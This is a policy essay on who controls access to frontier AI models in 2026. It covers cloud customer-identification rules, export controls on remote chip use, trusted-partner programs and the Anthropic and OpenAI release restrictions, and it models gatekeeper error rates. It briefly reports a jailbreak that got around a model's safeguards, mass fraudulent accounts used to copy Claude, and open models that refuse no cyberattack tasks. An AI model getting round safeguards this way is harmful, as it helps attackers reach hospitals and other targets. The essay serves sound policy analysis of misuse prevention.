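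Commerce proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024. US cloud companies would have to run a written customer identification program and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. For each foreign customer, they would collect a name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and the IP addresses used to reach the account. They would also have to identify the beneficial owners and verify the information they were given. A company would certify its program to Commerce every year, though Commerce could exempt it from the identification rules if it had an approved program for deterring abuse.

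Under a separate AI provision in the proposal, a cloud company would also have to tell Commerce when it knew that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. This provision came from Biden's order and was close to what Egan and Heim wanted. The identity checks were much broader, because they would apply to a foreigner renting an ordinary server as well as one renting thousands of AI chips.

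That breadth was the rule's main attraction and its main difficulty. A cloud company cannot know which customers are foreign until it asks everyone, so Americans would have to answer questions too. Criminals could claim to be American, and honest customers would have to trust the company with more personal information. Cloud companies also objected to the burden and the risk of losing business abroad. Egan and Heim had raised a similar concern about any scheme the United States adopted alone, since customers who valued privacy might move to countries with looser rules.

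Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025, so its 2024 proposal imposed no duties. Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the original basis for the AI reporting duty, but his own 2021 order still supported the identity checks.

### The gap in export law

US export controls long restricted the shipment of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips elsewhere. This was partly because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, decided in a 2009 opinion that its regulations did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. The bureau confirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

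The Remote Access Security Act would change the law more directly by letting Commerce control not only shipments of restricted technology but also a foreign person's remote use of it, including through a cloud service. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, and it went to the Senate. The bill would let Commerce make rules, and any list of facts that cloud companies had to verify would come later.

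Commerce also considers who will rent the chips when it decides whether to license a shipment. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires buyers of certain chips to run "rigorous" KYC procedures that prevent unauthorized remote access. License applicants must also list remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

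### What the November 2026 rule requires

A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It is meant to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by using data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Under the rule, anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to supply a lot of computing power to certain companies.

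The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. To apply the rule, a data center has to find out:

- **Where the customer is based.** The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.
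- **Where its ultimate parent is based.** A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese for this purpose if the company at the top of its ownership chain has its headquarters in China.
- **Who else owns or controls it.** The data center must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in those places.
- **Who will really use the chips.** The rule covers indirect access, so the data center cannot stop at a reseller's name.
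- **How much computing power is involved.** The license requirement applies only above a set amount.
- **Whether the work is exempt.** The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers.

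At the training speed used earlier, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers much smaller customers than a 10^26 threshold would. But it counts the chips available at one time, whereas Egan and Heim would count total operations. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s, just below the limit, for three months and perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a tenth of the outside estimates for GPT-4, so the company could train a useful model without needing a license.

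The limit can apply across several buildings if they are networked to work as a unit. Morrison Foerster advises operators to assess whether their sites might count together, and calls the method of adding up chips a key issue for industry to raise in public comments. A provider with many small Chinese customers would especially want to know whether those customers' chips count toward one total.

A data center's owner or operator cannot safely avoid the rule by asking no questions. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. If a data center begins to supply a covered company above the limit after delivery, its owner or operator will need a license. Those already doing so when the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or, in the Bureau of Industry and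 Security's words, "face future export restrictions". Owners and operators therefore have reason to monitor their customers' ownership as well as their chip use.

The rule still leaves others to catch most misuse. It doesn't cover a ransomware gang with a British shell company and one rented server, because the gang is outside the places the rule applies to and uses about one percent of the limit. The rule also appears not to cover a data center in the United States if its chips have never been exported. The 2024 proposal would have covered many foreign customers of US cloud companies, but not American criminals.

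### Which questions this layer can answer

Compute providers are well placed to tell a government who is training large models on rented chips. They can also help identify whom a customer is renting for, but only if ownership records are accurate and resellers disclose their customers. Billing records alone might show that a company in Singapore paid for 1,000 chips, but not whether it was renting them for someone else.

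Compute providers are poorly placed to judge what someone asks a model that another company runs. A deployer may rent 10,000 chips and serve millions of people, but the chip owner deals only with the deployer. If the impostor got into OpenAI's Daybreak program, his requests would be part of OpenAI's ordinary workload, and more checks on who owns OpenAI would not help the chip owner find him.

The hardest case is the small customer who runs an open-weight model on a rented server. The provider could verify the customer's identity, refuse anyone on an exclusion list and close the account after a credible complaint. If police traced an attack to the server, a verified name might also help them find the attacker. These measures would not reveal the customer's purpose beforehand, and the provider would have to check a great many harmless customers to have the attacker's name on file.

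## What happens when the government decides who gets access?

A government's decision can bind every company at once, unlike a refusal by one AI company or compute provider. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models and influenced which companies received a new OpenAI model first. It acted partly through export law and partly through requests, and officials and their critics still disagree about how much choice the AI companies had.

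### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to designate the strongest models as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for their developers. Under the text published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer could also "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access.

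The partners are supposed to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But it does not define a trusted partner, and the law firm A&O Shearman found no criteria for choosing one. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a hospital that missed out could not use it to challenge the decision.

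Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end with release to the trusted partners, although many news reports described them as a delay before public release. The article also notes that the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. A developer and the government could therefore agree to keep a model within that group indefinitely. The developer would have to consent, because the order does not authorize any mandatory license or clearance for releasing a model.

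### Why Anthropic withdrew its models from everyone

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a power that did not require consent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which notifies a company that it needs a license for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, had been on the market for three days.

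Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, someone had used the jailbreak to find a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that nearly all new releases would halt if this became the general standard for recalling a product.

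The directive applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Free Press Journal reported that the directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had deployed the public model to hundreds of millions of people. To keep serving Americans, it would have had to sort those users by nationality that evening. An email address and a payment card do not establish nationality, and a location in the United States would not have been enough, because the directive also covered foreigners living there.

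The government had decided who was eligible and left Anthropic to work out which users qualified. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they now need internal controls that can assess a user's nationality. Such controls would let a company obey a similar order without cutting off its American customers, but the company would have to build them before the order came.

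The legal basis was also disputed. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls this a strained fit for access to an AI model, partly because the model's answers do not exist until someone asks for them. Commerce could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the Biden-era rule that created the category covering a model's parameters.

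Commerce relaxed the ban in stages. On June 26, Lutnick told Anthropic that its safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. More than 100 companies and institutions would get access, though Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which ones. Everyone else remained barred from Mythos 5, and all foreign users remained barred from Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

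At the end of June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic's customers could use both models again, but they had no assurance that their access would last.

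### The preview of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. The request was not a license requirement, but it was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

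The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. Accounts of the government's part in choosing them vary:

- OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".
- Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation.
- Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

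All three could be true if OpenAI proposed the names and officials then cleared them. But someone who read only OpenAI's announcement would not learn that the government could reject a customer.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after 13 days in which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it further and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

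Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The text of the order supports the official, but Anthropic's experience two weeks earlier makes it harder to believe that the program is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the program is an involuntary licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches a similar conclusion and calls the action against Anthropic an implicit threat to other developers. But according to Axios' source, OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment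 cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation. It may still explain why OpenAI accepted a process it openly disliked.

### Gold Eagle and the secret framework

In July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Trump administration would decide which companies could use future frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice through programs such as Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' AI releases.

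The report also concerned Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House had launched with private companies that week to deal with software vulnerabilities. The June order had called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, so that several organizations did not scan the same software, and to confirm the findings. It would then decide which repairs were most urgent and help distribute them. None of this requires a list of people who may use a model. If officials approved partners through Gold Eagle, they would be giving it a job the order does not mention.

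The agencies met their August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Some details emerged after officials met leading technology companies on August 4, including a planned exemption for lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption would avoid the problem that a list of approved recipients has little effect once anyone can download the model.

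The secrecy made it hard for companies to apply. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said trusted-partner status might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported that outsiders did not understand the process. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. Large companies had read it, but most open-source developers had not had the chance.

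The administration had still not published the framework in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. OpenAI was still running its own program in November, and the security firm could at least read that program's requirements before applying.

### Which functions the government took over

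The government took on some parts of screening and left others almost untouched:

| Function | The government's part in 2026 | What companies still did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Set a classified threshold for models and barred foreigners from two of them; published no criteria for partners | Wrote the terms of their own programs |
| Verifying identity | Supplied no identity check | Checked their own customers |
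| Deciding eligibility | Cleared recipients of Mythos 5 and reportedly of the GPT-5.6 preview | Proposed or recruited partners and admitted other users |
| Monitoring use | Obtained Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity | Held and reviewed the usage records |
| Revoking access | Could change the Mythos 5 list or reimpose export controls | Closed individual accounts |

Officials focused on who was eligible for access, and only early in a model's life. The approved organizations made up a list of early recipients for a particular model, not a central registry of everyone cleared to use restricted abilities. Such a registry would have to cover many models and stay current after those models went on general sale.

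The difference matters to anyone missing from the list. A hospital is more likely to be missing because nobody proposed it than because officials distrust it. Once GPT-5.6 became generally available, the hospital could use the ordinary model without the government judging its character. It would still have to apply to OpenAI for fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work.

Approving an organization also does little to screen the people inside it. If a bank with 200,000 employees is a trusted partner, the bank and the deployer must still decide which employees can use the model and notice if one of them uses it to attack another bank.

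### China's identity layer

In China, the state instead helps online services establish who their users are, and the services do much of the monitoring themselves.

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires phone companies, internet providers, messaging services and sites where people publish information to collect users' real identities. Users usually meet this requirement on a website by registering with a mobile number, because the phone company has already checked an identity document. The website may show only a nickname, but the authorities can trace it to a person.

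China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", a category that includes software for generating text, images, audio and video, extended real-name requirements to AI. Providers must verify users' identities through a phone number, an identity card number, a company's registration code or the national identity service. They may not let unverified users publish information through the service. Separate rules for generative AI took effect that August. Regulators dropped an explicit real-name requirement from the draft of those rules, but the deep synthesis rules still applied. Providers that find someone using generative AI for illegal activity must restrict or end that person's access where appropriate, keep records and report to the authorities.

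In July 2025, rules took effect for a national online identity service, which China's Ministry of Public Security runs with other agencies. A person proves their identity to the service once, with an official document and usually a face scan. The service then issues an "internet number", a string of letters and digits that does not reveal the holder's name, and a matching digital certificate. When the person signs up to a participating website, the website checks with the service that the number belongs to a verified person. It generally may not also demand the person's name or identity card number. The rules make the service voluntary for users and websites, but users who decline it must still identify themselves another way where the law requires it.

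A comparable service that could confirm nationality would have helped Anthropic on June 12. Anthropic could have asked users for a confirmation and restored access to each American who supplied one, without collecting millions of passport photos itself. Users would still have needed time to enroll, so the service would have shortened the shutdown but not prevented it.

A real-name system would do much less to help a deployer tell the six-person security firm from the impostor, because the impostor's identity document could be genuine. The deployer would still need evidence that a hospital had authorized the work.

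China also controls which AI products reach the public. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes this as veto power over what citizens can access and what the products can output, and warns that US review of models before release could move in the same direction. Its argument is mainly about the power to approve models, not the power to verify users' identities, and a government could in principle have either without the other.

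### The case for a central decision

A government may know things about an applicant that an AI company cannot find out. Suppose an intelligence agency learns from an informant that the impostor's company works for a ransomware gang. The agency might not be able to show four AI companies the evidence without exposing the informant, but it could tell all four to refuse him. The AI companies would not discover the link by checking company registers, because his registration is genuine.

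This advantage is greatest when officials exclude someone they have reason to suspect. It is smaller when they must approve every legitimate user, because an intelligence agency probably has no file on a six-person security firm, and having no file is weak evidence that the firm can be trusted. The June 12 directive made little use of knowledge about individuals, since it barred foreigners as a class, including people Anthropic had hired.

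A central decision could also apply one standard to every company. Axios' source said that the government treated GPT-5.6 as it did because of the model's abilities, and that this was now normal for "models of that caliber". Under a shared standard, a careful company would not lose customers to a rival that admitted anyone. RUSI, a British defense think tank, argues that without one, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone and is easier to pressure.

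The two leading developers faced different procedures. The Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on Anthropic after it had launched its model, while White House officials asked OpenAI to hold a preview before launch. Officials may have learned from the first case and handled the second better. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials applied the same test to both companies, because they have not published it.

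The remaining argument is that a decision affecting national security arguably belongs with public officials rather than with a company that profits from selling access. In a remark quoted by Just Security, an OpenAI executive told Politico that no lab should be "making that decision unilaterally" about advanced systems. Governments already decide who may handle some dangerous pathogens, so there is a precedent for clearing users. Officials could also favor a rural water utility because its failure would harm many people, even if the utility would never be a valuable customer.

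Many critics of the 2026 events accept some version of this. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

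*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) defends the order itself as a framework for a workable system but objects that it is not mandatory. The White House, by contrast, defends the order on the ground that companies remain free to ignore it. Making it mandatory would require Congress to pass a law, which could also define what counts as a trusted partner.

### The case against

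The most immediate objection is that nobody can prepare for or challenge a test they cannot read. RUSI accepts that there are good reasons to give vetted experts more access than the public, but asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have when they are refused. It contrasts the US order with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in public law when officials may demand access to a model to evaluate it. The EU powers concern access for regulators rather than customers, but they show that a government can publish the rules for who runs a security test and why, while keeping the details of the test confidential.

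Some secrecy is reasonable, because impostors could use detailed criteria to get approved. That might justify withholding how officials investigate applicants, but it does not explain why a company cannot find out where to apply, what kinds of organization qualify or how long a decision takes. OpenAI publishes much of this information for Daybreak, although it also refuses to explain individual rejections.

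Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but refuses the Democratic National Committee. It also points out that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk". This dispute gives grounds for suspicion, but it does not show that officials chose the recipients of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 for political reasons. Because the names and reasons are unpublished, even an honest administration could not easily show that its choices were fair.

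Just Security argues that the order lets officials and leading AI companies control a point that others must pass through. The government gains influence without passing a law, and the companies gain official endorsement and some protection from competitors. This objection does not depend on anyone being corrupt. RUSI likewise suggests that trusted-partner status could be worth money because it may help a company win government contracts. If so, companies have a reason to seek the status even when they have no urgent security work to do with the model.

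Capacity is a more ordinary problem. Officials reportedly reviewed OpenAI's 20 or so preview customers one at a time, and they cleared just over 100 organizations for Mythos 5 during a period of daily talks with Anthropic. By September, OpenAI's Daybreak program had 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces. The comparison is not entirely fair, since previews are meant to be small, but a registry that covered every deployer would have to process far more applications than officials handled in June, and revisit them whenever a firm changed owners or a new model came out. A small office could cause long delays for defenders even if it made every decision correctly.

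The June 12 directive also excluded allies. As written, it barred British testers along with all other non-Americans, even though Anthropic had worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. RUSI expects such episodes to push other countries toward developing their own models or relying on open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. A US list might then reach fewer of the people it was meant to screen. RUSI may overstate how quickly this will happen, because building a frontier model is expensive, but foreign customers have now seen how suddenly they can lose access.

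Newcomers face a similar difficulty inside the United States. According to Just Security, A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively" and position themselves for trusted-partner status. A large bank can pay a law firm to do that and may already know the officials. The six-person firm has no government-relations team, and its hospital clients probably don't know whom to call. It could meet whatever standard the government uses and still never be considered.

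## Will a refused user simply go to the weakest gatekeeper?

A user whom one AI company refuses can apply to another. If the companies decide separately, an impostor needs only one of them to accept him by mistake, and he will presumably look for the company that makes the most mistakes. A single central decision would remove that option, at least for models that somebody still controls.

### The weakest-link argument

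The argument comes from the economics of public goods, such as flood protection, which benefit everyone in a place whether or not they helped to pay. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount a community gets is the sum of its members' contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the "best-shot" rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams look for the same software flaw and only one has to find it. Under the "weakest-link" rule, only the smallest counts, as when the sea comes in at the lowest stretch of a wall. In a correction to the article, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is the protection everyone gets.

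When each deployer screens its own users, screening looks like a weakest-link problem. If nine deployers check company documents carefully and the tenth accepts anything, an impostor goes to the tenth, and the other nine get little for the money they spent on checks.

According to economic theory, people should be least inclined to leave the effort to others under the weakest-link rule, because anyone who slacks also lowers their own protection. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed this. But the reasoning probably doesn't extend to AI companies. A lax deployer may win customers from stricter rivals, while most of the damage from an attack falls on the hospital, so the deployer has less reason to screen carefully.

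### Ten gatekeepers and one impostor

Real checks are neither perfect nor useless, so probabilities describe them better than a simple minimum does. Let qᵢ be the chance that gatekeeper i wrongly admits the impostor. If he applies to n gatekeepers and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one admits him is:

P = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

Nobody has published the real error rates, so these numbers are only illustrative. If each of ten gatekeepers has a 5 percent chance of admitting a refused user, the chance that at least one admits him is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If one of the ten is careless and has a 50 percent chance of admitting him, the overall chance rises to 1 − (0.95⁹ × 0.5), or about 68 percent.

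Under a pure weakest-link rule, the second figure would be 50 percent. It is higher because the nine strict gatekeepers also make mistakes. Still, improving the careless gatekeeper helps most. Halving its error rate would cut the impostor's chance from 68 to 53 percent, while halving the error rates of all nine strict gatekeepers would cut it only to 60 percent.

Centralizing the decision makes a wrongful admission rarer but more serious. One central check with a 5 percent error rate would admit an impostor 5 percent of the time. Ten separate gatekeepers would each need an error rate of about 0.5 percent to keep his chance of getting past at least one of them that low. But an impostor who passes the central check can use all ten providers, so on average he reaches 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 providers, the same as with ten separate checks that each have a 5 percent error rate.

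### When one admission is enough

The safer arrangement depends on how many providers the impostor needs. A single account with a capable model may be enough if he wants an exploit for one known flaw, but he needs accounts with at least two companies if he wants to search for flaws with one company's model and write exploits with another's.

| Providers the impostor needs | Chance with ten separate checks | Chance with one central check |
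|---|---|---|
| At least one | 40% | 5% |
| At least two | 9% | 5% |
| At least three | 1% | 5% |

An attacker who needs three different models would have a better chance against a central registry than against separate checks, if the registry's check were no more accurate than the others. With separate checks, his chances fall quickly as he needs more models because he has to pass a check for each one, whereas passing the registry's check once would admit him to all of them.

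Gatekeepers also control access to different abilities. An impostor who needs something like GPT-5.6-Cyber gains nothing from a lax deployer that offers only an ordinary model. If only two companies offer what he wants, and each wrongly admits 5 percent of impostors, his chance of getting it is just under 10 percent, however many other companies would admit him. The weakest-link argument is therefore stronger for abilities that many models share than for new ones.

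A deployer can also revoke a user's access after admitting them. If each deployer caught half of its impostors before they did harm, the effective error rate would be 2.5 percent and the 40 percent figure would fall to 22 percent. A deployer with a mediocre entry check and good monitoring could be safer than one with a strict entry check and no records.

### The same arithmetic for an honest firm

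Suppose every gatekeeper wrongly refuses 2 percent of legitimate users. With a central registry, that 2 percent would lose access to every provider at once.

The six-person security firm wants models from four companies. If each company independently has a 2 percent chance of refusing it, the chance that at least one does is higher, at about 8 percent, but the chance that all four do is 0.02⁴, or about one in six million. The firm would probably get most of what it needs and could keep working while it disputed a refusal.

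If 10,000 honest firms each wanted access to ten providers, a central registry would leave about 200 of them without access to any provider. Separate checks would refuse about 1,800 firms at least once, but almost certainly none everywhere. Both systems would produce about 2,000 refusals out of 100,000, but separate checks would spread them across more firms. That could decide whether a small firm survives, since it would probably lose one supplier instead of all ten.

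This protection is worth less when the models are poor substitutes for one another. A firm that needs GPT-6 Cyber for a particular job gains little from being approved to use another model. A wrongful refusal by a central gatekeeper might also be easier to correct, since the firm would have to win only one appeal.

### Why errors are seldom independent

All of these figures for separate checks assume that gatekeepers make mistakes independently. That is doubtful when deployers hire outside companies to verify identities, as OpenAI does with Persona. If ten deployers used the same company, a forged passport that fooled it once would probably fool it for all ten.

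Suppose the vendor passes the impostor's documents 20 percent of the time. If he passes, each deployer reviews him independently and has a 25 percent chance of approving him. Every deployer still has an error rate of 5 percent (0.2 × 0.25). But the chance that at least one of the ten admits him is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰), or 19 percent, because 80 percent of the time he fails the vendor's check and no deployer admits him.

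| Arrangement, each with a 5% error rate | Chance of at least one admission | Average number of providers reached | Average number if he gets in anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent checks | 40% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Ten checks that share a vendor | 19% | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| One central check | 5% | 0.5 | 10 |

A shared vendor therefore moves the system some of the way toward a central registry, even if nobody planned one. If the vendor's software cannot read a country's identity cards, honest users from that country may fail screening at every deployer, with no public office to hear their appeal. The deployers' own reviews preserve some independence, though. OpenAI, for example, turned away the security researcher whom Persona and Anthropic had both accepted.

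An impostor's results at different deployers are also correlated because they depend on his skill. A skilled forger with a real registered company may do well at every deployer, and a clumsy one at none. An impostor may also learn from a refusal and submit a better application to the next deployer, which would make ten attempts more dangerous than the formula implies.

New false identities are another problem, especially for a central check. The 5 percent figure assumes that the impostor gets one attempt. If he can apply under ten different names, with an independent 5 percent chance each time, his chance of success rises to 40 percent, and one success still gives him access to all ten providers. Separate checks would suffer too, because using ten identities at each of ten providers would give him 100 attempts, and he would almost certainly get in somewhere. But the central registry would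 lose much of its advantage over separate checks.

A refused user who reapplies under false identities needs 1/q attempts on average, where q is the gatekeeper's error rate. He would need 20 identities at a gatekeeper with a 5 percent error rate, but only two at a careless one with a 50 percent rate. Central clearance is more valuable to him because it works everywhere, so he might pay for more attempts to get it.

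The registry would receive every application, so it could notice the same face, address or bank account under several names. If ten deployers each received one of those applications, they could find the match only by sharing records. Much of the case for a central check therefore depends on how hard it would be for one person to apply to the registry twice.

### Fraudulent accounts and resold access

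False identities are available in large numbers, at least for ordinary accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from its Claude models. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them for MiniMax. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

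Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic has since strengthened verification for educational accounts, startups and security research programs, and it shares technical warning signs with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

These figures don't measure how easily an impostor could enter a trusted access program. Anthropic gave no number for failed attempts, and getting an ordinary account is much easier than getting approval for Daybreak Red. These companies were also unusual in needing a huge number of exchanges, because they were trying to copy a model. One account was therefore of little use to them, and the volume made them easier to notice. A ransomware gang might need only a few hundred exchanges, fewer than each of these accounts produced on average.

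On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API is the connection through which other software uses a model.

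This is what the weakest-link argument predicts, since open models and illegal resellers are the two sources least likely to involve any screening. It doesn't prove that screening drove the attackers there, because they may have chosen open models for their low cost without ever applying to OpenAI or Anthropic. The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. For attacks like these, a hospital would probably gain more from fixing its own systems than from stricter checks at a frontier deployer.

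There is no direct measurement of how often different gatekeepers refuse the same bad applicant. The closest equivalent comes from biology, where researchers have placed test orders with DNA suppliers.

### The gatekeeper that never refuses

An open-weight model is a gatekeeper with q = 1. Once it is available, its term in the formula is 1 − 1 = 0, so the whole product is zero and the impostor's chance of success is 100 percent. The other gatekeepers' error rates no longer matter for anything the open model can do.

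The leading open models come close to this description in practice. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or dual-use biology in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer cannot monitor every copy of a model, ban its users or withdraw it after releasing the weights. The developer of a closed model can revoke the account of a user it wrongly admitted.

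Cost is not much of an obstacle either. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a computer network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The US vetting framework explicitly exempts open models, as Dahlkamp and colleagues reported. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the unpublished text says that nothing in it should be read as restricting such models after their release. The exemption partly reflects the limits of a voluntary scheme. American companies cooperate because they want good relations with the government, which Chinese developers have little reason to seek. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the framework covers companies that already screen their users but leaves out models that people can use without being screened.

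Other measures could reach some users of Chinese models. Axios reports that the administration had considered letting US companies host these models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It had also considered putting the developers on the Entity List and officially warning against using their models. These measures would mostly affect law-abiding companies. The impostor could still run a copy on his own machine or a server abroad.

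### How far behind are open models?

Screening can still limit access to capabilities that only closed models have. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, meaning the time since a closed model first performed as well as today's best open model.

AISI tested models on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated networks that they had to break into step by step. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compared the models' scores on an index of cyber abilities. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index of general ability instead.

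| Estimate | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry, October 2026, cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026, general | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model | 93 days, or about 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026, general | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days, or about 6 months |

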